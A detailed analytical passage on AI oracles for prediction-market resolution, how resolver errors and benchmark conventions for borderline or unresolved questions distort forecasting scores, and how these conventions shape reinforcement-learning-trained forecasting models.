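One remedy for an unreliable model is to ask several. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. All three received the same search results for each question, ten at most, and had to answer Yes or No with a confidence level.

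The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to 83.4%. Answering No to every question would have scored 59%.

The three models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Their majority vote therefore fell well short of the 91% or so that three models would reach if each were right 82% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 66% on cryptocurrency and 58% on companies.

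In the second design, each model read the others' reasoning and could revise its answer before the vote. Accuracy fell to 76.1%. Most of the drop came before the debate, perhaps because the prompts differed. The final scores imply that each model was right only 75% or 76% of the time before it read the others' arguments, compared with 81% or 82% when tested alone. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Kota concludes that confident but wrong arguments led models to abandon correct answers, but these changes are too few and too evenly balanced to explain most of the drop. The experiment gives no reason to add a debate, but it doesn't show that debating does much harm.

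Kota's more useful result is about when to pass a question to a person. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three independent answers matched and whether the models' average confidence was above its median of 0.91.

| Independent answers | Questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

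Under the proposed rule, the system would resolve the first group automatically and send the other 626 questions to people. About 12 errors would remain among the automatic resolutions, and people would catch the other 191 or so if they made no mistakes. At FutureSearch's 13 minutes per question, their review would take about 136 hours. The rule may do somewhat worse on new questions, since Kota chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions.

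None of this tests borderline outcomes directly. The benchmark records every question as Yes or No, following Kalshi's decisions. The models could not abstain, and Kota leaves that option to future work. Agreement between models also doesn't reliably show whether a case is borderline, because three models could confidently read "suit" the same way while thousands of traders read it differently.

### Resolvers in use

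UMA launched an AI resolver called the Optimistic Truth Bot in March 2025 (UMA, 2025). It follows live Polymarket questions and publishes a recommendation of Yes, No, 50–50 or "too early", but it puts up no bond, so it loses no money when it is wrong. One component sends questions about crypto prices and sports scores to a program that fetches the data directly, and open-ended questions to a model that searches the web and must cite its sources. Another component then checks the answer. Kota puts the cost at about half a cent per resolution, and gives the bot's overall accuracy as roughly 90% in one passage and 78% in another.

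The checking component rejects an answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite one. This catches faulty data feeds, but it makes the resolver depend on the traders it is supposed to grade. In the Strategy market, Yes traded at 12 cents, which implied 88% confidence in No, so the bot would have rejected Yes regardless of the filing. It would also have rejected Yes in the market on the F-15E rescue, where the price of Yes fell almost to zero before the market resolved to Yes.

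After four failed attempts, the bot answers "too early", waits five minutes and tries again. This is sensible when a score has not yet come in. But on a question that will never become clearer, a bot that kept answering "too early" would never give the 50–50 answer that UMA's guidance calls for.

In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, describes testing a single-model resolver on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with over $100,000 in trading. According to Kota, the resolver was right on 89.3% of outcomes overall, 99.7% in sports and 84.3% in politics. Heavily traded markets get more news coverage, which probably makes them easier to resolve. Chainlink already supplies the prices for Polymarket's 5- and 15-minute crypto markets. For subjective questions, its *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* says only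 that the company is building a "hybrid" system.

The venture capital firm a16z crypto describes a proposal in which a market's creator would fix the resolving model's exact version and prompt on the blockchain, where traders could inspect both before betting. They would then forecast the model's answer instead of the voters'. This could help with borderline outcomes, because traders could run the model on invented cases to learn how it interprets a word like "suit". The answer would still be uncertain, since GPT-4o gave the same answer three times in only 64% of markets in Wen and colleagues' test. A known resolver is also easier to attack, because anyone could test which planted web pages would change its answer.

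### What wrong resolutions reward

Suppose a resolver flips a share e of outcomes at random, recording Yes as No and No as Yes equally often. An event with probability q then ends up as a recorded Yes in two ways. It can happen and be recorded correctly, or fail to happen and be recorded wrongly. The best forecast is the sum of the two:

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

With 5% of outcomes flipped (e = 0.05), the best forecast is 6.8% for a 2% event and 93.2% for a 98% event. Midpoint coding pulls the best forecast towards one half by exactly the same amount when it records 10% of outcomes as 0.5.

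FutureSearch's error rate is close to 5%, but half of the errors in its sample were questions that should have been annulled. Of the 97 questions that had an answer, two were resolved the wrong way, so e is about 0.02 when only flipped answers count. At that rate, the best forecast for an event with a 2% probability is 3.9%, which is still almost double the true probability.

Randomly flipped outcomes hurt forecasters who have good reason to be confident. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance, while another, with poorer information, gives it 7%. If the resolver makes no mistakes, the first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.0025. If it flips 5% of outcomes at random, the second's is better by 0.0023, and collecting more questions of this kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

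Ignoring the flips worsens the expected Brier score by at most e², or 0.0025 here. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss has no such limit. If an event's true probability is 2%, a forecaster who submits 2% does worse by an expected 0.036 than one who accounts for the flips and submits 6.8%. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, ignoring the flips adds 0.15 to the expected loss.

Errors that lean one way do more damage than random errors, even at the same error rate. A resolver that flips 5% of outcomes at random gets 5% of questions wrong. If half of all events happen, so does a resolver that never marks a No as Yes but marks one in ten Yes outcomes as No.

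| True chance of Yes | Best forecast, 5% random flips | Best forecast, one Yes in ten missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 32% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 88.2% |

Random flips raise low forecasts and lower high ones, so the effects partly cancel in an average, whereas missed Yeses lower every forecast. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a share e of questions is graded wrongly, an honest forecaster loses an average of e²/3 per question to random flips and 4e²/3, four times as much, to missed Yeses. Missed Yeses also reward a forecaster who habitually underrates change, and this habit can be mistaken for good judgment.

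Language models may lean towards No, because an event can happen without much coverage and a resolver that treats an empty search as a No will miss it. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Answering it requires searching the list itself, and the Gemini agents got it wrong.

In four of the failures that Kota describes in detail, the models answered No when the correct answer was Yes. One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level. The search results contained only old forecasts, and all three models took the lack of actual index values as a sign that the index had not risen that far. Another was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion,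 but the models answered No because none of the sources confirmed that the bill had become law.

Kota doesn't report how many errors went in each direction, and FutureSearch's hand-check found only one in each, too few to show whether errors lean one way. At the same rate, a check of 1,000 questions would find about 20 flipped answers. That would be enough to detect a strong lean, but the check would take more than 200 hours at 13 minutes per question.

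## What forecasting benchmarks do with unclear and unresolved questions

A forecasting benchmark needs a rule for questions that have no usable answer, either because the question is unclear or, much more often, because it hasn't resolved yet. The main benchmarks for language models use different rules, and the choice of rule can affect which forecaster ranks first.

### The rules of the main benchmarks

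*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with two kinds of questions. Market questions come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For dataset questions, a program fills in templates from public data. One such question is whether it will be warmer at a French weather station on one date than on another.

ForecastBench's dataset questions rarely have borderline outcomes because a program resolves them by comparing two numbers. For example, on a question about whether the second of two temperatures is higher, a tie resolves to No. However, ForecastBench always uses the latest figures, so a revision to the data can change a score that was already given.

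ForecastBench adopts the source platform's resolution for market questions. The paper defines an outcome as 0 or 1, and its section on resolution has no rule for questions that the platform annuls or settles at a fraction. If the benchmark uses the platform's result unchanged, the best forecast depends on which platform the question came from. In the running example, the best forecast is 0.375 on Metaculus if administrators annul the borderline case, but 0.40 on Polymarket if voters choose 50–50.

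Metaculus runs AI tournaments called FutureEval. Its competition rules exclude Annulled and Ambiguous questions from scoring and give Metaculus sole discretion over every resolution. The company can correct a resolution after announcing the winners, but its general policy is to leave prizes and placements unchanged. Bots answer numeric questions with a probability distribution, so a near miss earns a better score without a special rule for partial credit.

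FutureX releases new questions every week at four levels of difficulty. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes the first level as a choice from a few options and the second as questions with several correct answers. The third and fourth levels are open-ended. FutureX gives partial credit for incomplete lists and for numbers that are close. The four levels make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the overall score, so a system that earned half credit on every open-ended question and nothing elsewhere would get 35 points out of 100, five more than a system that answered the first two levels perfectly and failed the rest.

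Because of this weighting, the partial-credit rules can affect the final score more than everything else in the benchmark. Researchers who study probability forecasts sometimes avoid these rules. For example, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares systems only on the first two levels, which carry 30% of the official score.

Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, grades models on accuracy, calibration and the economic value of their forecasts. Its paper, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), reports results for more than 1,300 resolved events. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* uses both FutureX and FutureWorld, a newer benchmark with daily questions, and scores only the questions that have resolved.

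| Benchmark | Questions that count | Questions still open | What forecasters submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 rules | Open and resolved | Scored against the crowd's latest forecast | Probability of Yes |
| ForecastBench, main leaderboard in August 2026 | Resolved | Left out | Probability of Yes |
| Metaculus FutureEval | Resolved, except Annulled and Ambiguous | Left out | Probabilities, or a distribution for numbers |
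| FutureX | Resolved | Left out | Choices, lists and numbers, with partial credit |
| Prophet Arena | Resolved | Left out | Probabilities |

Benchmarks seldom publish how many questions they drop. Metaculus reports 327 questions for the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, of which 297 were scored. It doesn't explain the difference, so the other 30 can't be assumed to have been annulled. Its own bots forecast on an average of 307 questions, so they answered some that weren't scored. Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters on 99 questions, after removing any that it had annulled or that "otherwise had resolution issues".

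Unresolved questions leave a bigger gap on ForecastBench. In July 2024, superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered a set of questions that included 90 from markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, found that 57 of the 90 had resolved by August 2026. The other 33, more than a third, were still missing from the superforecasters' score after two years.

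### Scoring open questions against the crowd

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that some of ForecastBench's market questions have resolution dates as late as December 31, 2050. ForecastBench (Karger et al.) therefore scored open questions against the crowd forecast. Each night, it calculated the squared difference between the model's forecast and the source platform's crowd forecast from the day before. Once the platform resolved the question, the official outcome replaced the crowd forecast.

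They justified this by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. That is a good reason to trust the score when a question is close to resolving, but a weaker one when the question will stay open until 2050.

#### When a substitute gives the right ranking

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied scores that replace the outcome with a proxy that is available sooner. One of their examples is an intelligence agency that wants to assess a job candidate's forecasts immediately. They concentrate on the squared score, for which a short calculation is enough to determine when a proxy works.

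Suppose two forecasters submit p and r, and the grader compares both with a number z. The difference between their scores is

(p − z)² − (r − z)² = (p − r)(p + r − 2z).

Since z is not squared on the right-hand side, the expected difference depends only on the average value of z. The grader can use a crowd price instead of the outcome if, for any given pair of forecasts, the price is right on average. The expected difference will then be the same as if the grader had waited for the outcome.

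A price can measure the gap more precisely than a 0-or-1 outcome because it usually varies less. This may help explain why Witkowski and colleagues found, in data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, that their method was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

The proxy can be a market price or an average of the participants' forecasts. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* suggests an "extremized" average, which is the plain average moved away from one half. Plain averages are often too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. One way to extremize is to square the odds, which turns an average of 0.70 into about 0.84.

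#### Why copying wins

The condition fails when a forecaster copies the proxy. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 0.30, but the market puts half of them at 0.40 and half at 0.20, so its prices are right on average. An expert submits 0.30 for every event, while a copier submits the market price.

| Grader's comparison | Expert | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Current market price | 0.01 | 0 |
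| Final outcome (expected score) | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The copier gets a perfect score against the price, although the expert's forecasts are better. The prices are right on average across the set, but not for a given pair of forecasts. Whenever the copier forecasts 0.40, the price is 0.10 too high.

The expert can still overtake the copier before the questions resolve, because ForecastBench compared forecasts with later prices, not the prices models saw in their prompts. The expert scores better on a question once its price has moved more than halfway from 0.40 to 0.30. If the question won't resolve for decades, the price could take a long time to move that far.

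The treatment of missing answers further increased the crowd's advantage. If a model gave no forecast on a market question, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd's number from the day forecasts were due. They conceded that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want models to do better just by collecting prices from the market websites.

ForecastBench also listed an "Imputed Forecaster" that left every question blank. On the market questions in the large 2024 set, it had a Brier score of 0.048, better than the 0.069 of the best individual model in the published top 50. On the market questions in the smaller set that people also answered, it narrowly beat the superforecasters' median, with 0.073 against 0.074. It did badly overall because ForecastBench filled in 0.5 for its missing forecasts on dataset questions.

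Models learned to do much the same. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update on the benchmark by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. The model repeated the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the market by a median of half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions at the time.

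#### Copying after the change in scoring

When a benchmark scores only resolved questions, it doesn't reward forecasters for matching a wrong market price. By August 2026, according to Dominus, ForecastBench's main leaderboard subtracted the market's Brier score from the forecast's on each resolved market question. The market's score was based on its price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who submitted that price would get zero, and anyone who improved on it would get a negative score.

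Copying still works well because market prices are accurate. ForecastBench converts its scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 0.5 gives 50. Dominus calculates that copying the price shown in the prompt would score about 70.9 on market questions, even though that price is ten days older than the one used for scoring. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the leading system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would.

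ForecastBench also gives its own baseline models the same questions with and without the market price. The typical index score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The models would have done even better if they had submitted the market price unchanged.

This makes it hard to judge independent skill from the market score. A model that scores 70 could be an average forecaster or a program that copies one number from its prompt. Dominus proposes marking the copier's score on the leaderboard. This would help readers and take almost no effort, but it wouldn't show which models had copied, because a model's forecasts can also resemble the market's when it has found the same evidence.

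### What happens when only resolved questions count

Leaving out open questions skews the sample toward Yes, because a question with a deadline can usually resolve Yes early but usually can't resolve No until the deadline passes.

A benchmark might have 100 questions on whether something will happen within five years, each with a 20% chance of Yes. If the events are spread evenly over the five years, about four will have happened after one year, and only those four questions will have resolved. One forecaster might have submitted 0.20 for every question and another 0.90.

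| When and how the grader scores | Forecasts of 0.20 | Forecasts of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, resolved questions only | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| After one year, open questions scored against an accurate price | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| After five years, all questions | 0.16 | 0.65 |

After one year, the less accurate forecaster is far ahead on the resolved questions. ForecastBench's original rule avoids this mistake because it also counts the 96 open questions. In the second row, the price has dropped to about 17%, which is the chance that an event that hasn't happened yet will happen in the remaining four years.

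The distortion is usually smaller in real question sets because they mix short and long deadlines. Metaculus avoided it in its spring tournament by choosing questions that would resolve between January and May 2026, which gave both Yes and No answers time to arrive. But its continuous model leaderboard runs models on most of Metaculus's open questions and scores the models as those questions resolve, so an early Yes on a long question can count years before a No could.

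*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) divides the problems with tests of language model forecasters into two groups. The first is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model, and the second is that performance on a test may not carry over to real-world forecasting. Keeping only resolved questions can cause both.

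Leakage can occur in a backtest, where researchers ask models to forecast old questions as if the answers were still unknown. Suppose a test from 2026 contains a resolved question on whether something will happen by 2030. A model that knows the test's date can infer from the question's inclusion alone that the answer is probably Yes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) cites Hindcast, a recent benchmark that replays prediction markets. Researchers using that format would need to check for this clue.

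Live tests prevent this kind of leakage only if systems submit their forecasts before the deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* calculated Brier scores on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, but excluded three systems that had submitted forecasts too late, since they could have looked up the answers.

The other problem is that results may not carry over to real forecasting, even if nothing leaks. A benchmark of clean questions measures how well a model predicts events with clear outcomes. Someone who uses the model to plan for a peace agreement or a new law also needs to know how it handles cases where the agreement or law is only partly carried out. The benchmark won't show whether the best model on clean questions is overconfident about messy ones.

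It also matters when questions are removed. ForecastBench uses a language model to remove low-quality questions before anyone forecasts, and it favors heavily traded markets. The filter can't depend on outcomes that don't exist yet, so an honest probability is still the best forecast on the remaining questions. The score covers a narrower range of questions. Removing questions after the event can also change the best forecast, as annulment does on a forecasting platform.

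Filtering also affects how much evidence a benchmark contains. *AIA Forecaster* describes a set of 322 questions filtered from a prediction market. Each question is forecast on five different dates, which gives 1,610 test items but still only 322 outcomes, so one doubtful resolution affects five items.

### When the convention decides the winner

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. On the 92 clear ones, model A has a mean Brier score of 0.150 and model B has 0.155. The other eight have borderline outcomes, which is about the share of questions that Metaculus has historically annulled. On each of those eight, A assigns a probability of 0.9 and B assigns 0.5.

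| Treatment of the eight borderline questions | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 0.150 | 0.155 | A |
| Recorded as 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.143 | B |
| Forced to Yes | 0.139 | 0.163 | A |
| Forced to No | 0.203 | 0.163 | B |

The models' forecasts are the same in every row. A is slightly better on the clear questions, and its confident answers on the borderline ones raise or lower its score depending on the grader. Midpoint coding favors B because it counts borderline outcomes as 0.5, which is exactly what B forecast, whether from good judgment or because it lacked information.

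A resolver who decides case by case could record some of the eight as Yes and others as No. A wins if at least six are Yes, but B wins by 0.0002 if five are. The grader could also record a fraction or a market price instead of Yes or No. A then wins if the average recorded value is above about 0.63.

Fewer than eight borderline questions would change the result. With only four among the 100, midpoint coding would still put B ahead. Forcing a single question to No would also put B ahead, because A would lose 0.56 more than B on that question and lead by only 0.495 in total on the other 99.

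Changing one outcome from Yes to No changes the gap between two models' Brier scores by twice the difference between their forecasts. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap changes by 0.80 on that question, or by 0.008 in an average over 100 questions. The example uses forecasts that are far apart to make the effect clear. Two models that both copy the market would give nearly the same forecast on a borderline question, so its resolution would hardly affect their ranking.

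#### The gaps on current leaderboards

In the example, switching from annulment to midpoint coding changes the gap between A and B by 0.013, and switching from forced Yes to forced No changes it by 0.064. Leading forecasters' scores often differ by less than 0.064. Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model in October 2025. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gave 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for each of the two best models, a gap of 0.017.

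By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. In Dominus' August figures for market questions, Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047.

The superforecasters' figure is based on 57 questions. If they had said 0.9 on one of them while the market said 0.5, changing its outcome from Yes to No would move their average by 0.014, three times the gap between them and Cassi. A single doubtful outcome could therefore matter, though Dominus' data don't show that any of the 57 had one.

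Metaculus measures the gap between people and bots on a logarithmic scale. In spring 2026, its team of ten professionals beat the team of top bots by an average of 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell to 0.26 points in the next tournament.

These points are differences between natural logarithms, multiplied by 100. If one team says 0.9 and the other says 0.5, the first team gains 59 points if the question resolves Yes and loses 161 if it resolves No. Changing one such resolution would move an average over 99 questions by 2.2 points, which is more than the professionals' lead in either tournament.

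Metaculus doesn't treat either lead as statistically significant. For spring, its 95% interval runs from a 2.37-point lead for the bots to a 4.87-point lead for the professionals. The interval reflects variation in scores between questions, but doesn't account for possible errors in the recorded outcomes. A benchmark could check how much its conventions matter by publishing the forecasts on annulled questions and recalculating the ranking with those questions counted first as Yes, then as No, then as 0.5.

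## What a forecaster learns from each convention in training

Developers can train a model on resolved questions as well as grade it on them. The convention for borderline outcomes then affects how the model forecasts later questions, including those a different grader will resolve.

### The training loop

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with the highest rewards. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability p. Its reward was −(p − y)², the Brier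 score with the sign flipped so that higher is better.

Developers usually choose events from after the model's original training data ends, so they know the outcome and the model does not.

A reward means little by itself, because a poor score may be the best anyone could do on a hard question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, therefore has the model forecast each question several times, often four or eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. This difference is called the forecast's advantage. Training makes the reasoning behind a forecast more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

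If a model forecasts 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on a question that turns out to be borderline, each forecast's advantage depends on what the grader records.

| Grader's record | Forecast 0.2 | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 0.4 | Forecast 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | +0.095 | +0.045 | −0.025 | −0.115 |
| 0.5 | −0.055 | −0.005 | +0.025 | +0.035 |
| Yes | −0.205 | −0.055 | +0.075 | +0.185 |
| Dropped | none | none | none | none |

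If the grader drops a borderline question, the model gets no training signal from it. Training on clear cases will still change the model's forecasts on similar questions, but the model never learns how the unclear ones are resolved.

Recording 0.5 pulls the model's forecast towards 0.5. Each advantage in the 0.5 row is the average of the advantages for No and Yes, so midpoint coding has the same average effect as choosing No or Yes by coin toss, with less noise. The two ways of scoring a half differ only by a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average, so they train the same model.

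Forcing the resolver to choose an answer shifts the model's forecasts more than the other conventions do, and the direction of the shift depends on the resolver's habits. If a resolver records No whenever evidence is missing, the model learns to forecast low on events that get little news coverage, even when they are likely to happen.

A single question changes a model very little. Out of 1,000 questions like the running example, about 300 would come out Yes, 500 No and 200 borderline. If the model can't tell in advance which will be borderline, then after perfect training under the Brier score it would forecast the average label. That average is 0.30 if borderline cases count as No, 0.375 if the grader drops them, 0.40 if they count as 0.5 and 0.50 if they count as Yes, the same four forecasts as before.

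A person who changes platforms can read the new rules and adjust, but a trained model will probably keep its old convention unless its training covered several conventions and its prompts showed which one applied. If a model trained with borderline cases dropped then forecasts for a grader who counts them as Yes, its expected Brier score is 0.016 worse than it could be.

A model may also learn to recognize questions likely to have borderline outcomes, such as those that depend on a word like "suit". Midpoint coding would then make it more cautious on those questions and leave it confident on clear ones. Dropping borderline cases does not train it to treat the two kinds differently.

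### When the algorithm changes the best forecast

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event happens one time in ten and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.1. Without this division, each Yes pushes the forecasts up nine times as hard as each No pushes them down. There are nine times as many Nos, so the pushes balance and the forecasts stay near 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push about equally strong, so the forecasts drift towards 0 because Nos are more common.

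In the running example, a model trained on the 800 clear cases would drift from a forecast of 0.375 towards 0. With midpoint coding, the Yes and borderline cases, 500 in total, would push any forecast between 0 and 0.5 up as hard as the 500 No cases would push it down, so training would have no definite target in that range.

Turtel and colleagues observed this kind of overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% outside that range without it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the mathematics in *AlphaBet* to questions with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten forecasts or favor the wrong outcome. They trained models with and without the division on the same data and found that it worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores but hardly changed how often the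 model's top choice was right. Several of the studies below leave out the division.

### How the training studies treated unclear outcomes

An earlier method used outcomes to select examples for a model to imitate. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) trained a model on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the crowd's. If a resolver forces a borderline case to No, this selection favors arguments for No.

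#### Studies that give no rule

Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 Polymarket questions and added 100,000 program-generated ones in a second experiment. They averaged seven runs of their best model to reach a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. They treat every outcome as 0 or 1 and don't mention 50–50 resolutions. To avoid including too many questions that resolved Yes early, they limited the test set to questions that were due to close before they built it. They describe no such limit for the training set, so it may have contained too many Yes outcomes.

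Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. On this scale, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mantic doesn't say how it handled unclear outcomes. If its resolver tended to choose No for these, the tournament might not reveal it, because events of this kind usually don't happen. Only 18.8% of the equivalent questions in the previous tournament resolved Yes, and answering 18.8% to every one would have scored 22.3.

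Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search the web during training, with filters to block later information. They trained on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, again with outcomes of 0 or 1 and no stated rule for 50–50 markets. On 265 test questions, their model scored 0.254, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than always answering 0.5, which would have scored 0.25, although training did improve their model's calibration. Changing the recorded outcome of one question could reverse the two models' order if their forecasts on it differed by about 0.27.

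#### Studies that drop unclear cases

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to resolve 5,120 generated training questions. They discarded any that Gemini could not resolve with high confidence. Training with the logarithmic score improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 questions from their own question generator.

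They argue that the resolver's mistakes add noise but can't make the reward depend on the model's own output, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. They are right that the reward can't depend on the output, but the mistakes are only noise if they don't favour one answer, and even random flips pull the best forecast towards one half. If the resolver wrongly grades one in ten Yes outcomes as No, a model trained on its answers should learn to forecast 27% for a 30% event. Such forecasts would also score better on the 500 generated questions, because the same resolver graded them. The Metaculus questions had their own resolutions, and the model improved more on those, so a large bias seems unlikely.

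Discarding uncertain cases could instead teach the model to forecast too high if a No is harder to confirm than a Yes, as it is for some Metaculus questions.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on live questions. Each evening the models forecast 500 events due the next day, and the system looked for the outcomes about 24 hours later. Over five days, it found no outcome for an average of 35.65% of the questions and dropped them. Some sources published results late, and some events had been postponed or canceled.

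Dropping a question because its source is late does no harm if the delay is unrelated to the answer, as it may be. But when an event is postponed past its date, the answer is usually No. If every dropped question was a No, a 30% event would appear as Yes in 47% of the training examples (0.30/0.6435). Han and colleagues don't report how the missing outcomes split between Yes and No, but they acknowledge that their rule wastes questions whose answers would have appeared a day or two later.

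*AlphaBet* took its training questions from a collection of resolved Polymarket events described in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A yes-or-no market counts as Yes if its final price is at least 0.99 and as No if it is at most 0.01, so a market that resolved 50–50 gets no label. The published selection counts don't show how many markets this rule excluded.

Another of the collection's filters removes events if the market had, on average, given the eventual outcome more than about a 95% chance. Suppose the market correctly gives 100 events a 97% chance for most of the time they are traded. The filter removes the 97 that happen, but the three that don't can stay, because the market had given their actual outcome a low chance. A model trained on the remaining events would learn to give near-certain events too low a chance. The test events went through the same filter, so the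 test would reward this error. Afifi and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering on the market price at the forecast date, which doesn't depend on the outcome.

*AlphaBet* improved its base model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (on a scale from 0 to 2) on the later events. It trained the model on 1,028 events, at an average of nearly four dates each. Using several dates per event helped the model learn, but it also means that one doubtful resolution affects about four training examples.

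#### Open-ended answers

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the forecaster gives a short answer, such as a name, and the probability that it is right. A language model generated about 745,000 candidate questions with answers from news articles. Another model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer, and further filtering left 52,183. During training, a third model compares the forecaster's answer with the correct one and must mark it right or wrong, so the forecaster learns to report its estimate of the chance that this grader will accept the answer.

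The reward builds on *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models to state their confidence in answers to many kinds of questions. Their reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty based on the stated confidence q, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². This improved calibration while keeping accuracy high. Because correctness is binary, a half-right answer still has to count as right or wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

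Chandak and colleagues found that this reward gives a model little reason to guess on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, reported at 5% confidence, earns an average of only 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding another point for a correct answer raises the guess's average to 0.0525 without changing the best confidence to report. After this change, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Their final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on the 302 test questions than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

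#### Training without outcomes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* uses a language model's grades instead of outcomes as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model grades the forecaster's search, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes, and gives −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. In an earlier check of 150 forecasts, those with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as the rest, so outcomes alone would not have exposed the errors.

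This reward doesn't depend on any convention for grading borderline outcomes, so developers could keep borderline questions in the training set. The model learns the judge's habits and gets no direct information about how a resolver treats unclear cases. On 126 Polymarket questions, the base model scored 0.193 (lower is better). Training on example forecasts improved this to 0.162, and two reinforcement learning methods reached 0.160 and 0.147.

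| Study | Training questions | Reward | Unclear outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket; 100,000 generated | Brier | No stated rule |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 generated; about 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier | Drops questions without a clear answer |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 generated | Logarithmic | Drops them |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 generated | Brier | No stated rule |
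| Han and colleagues | 500 a day for eight days | Brier | Drops them if no outcome is available on time |
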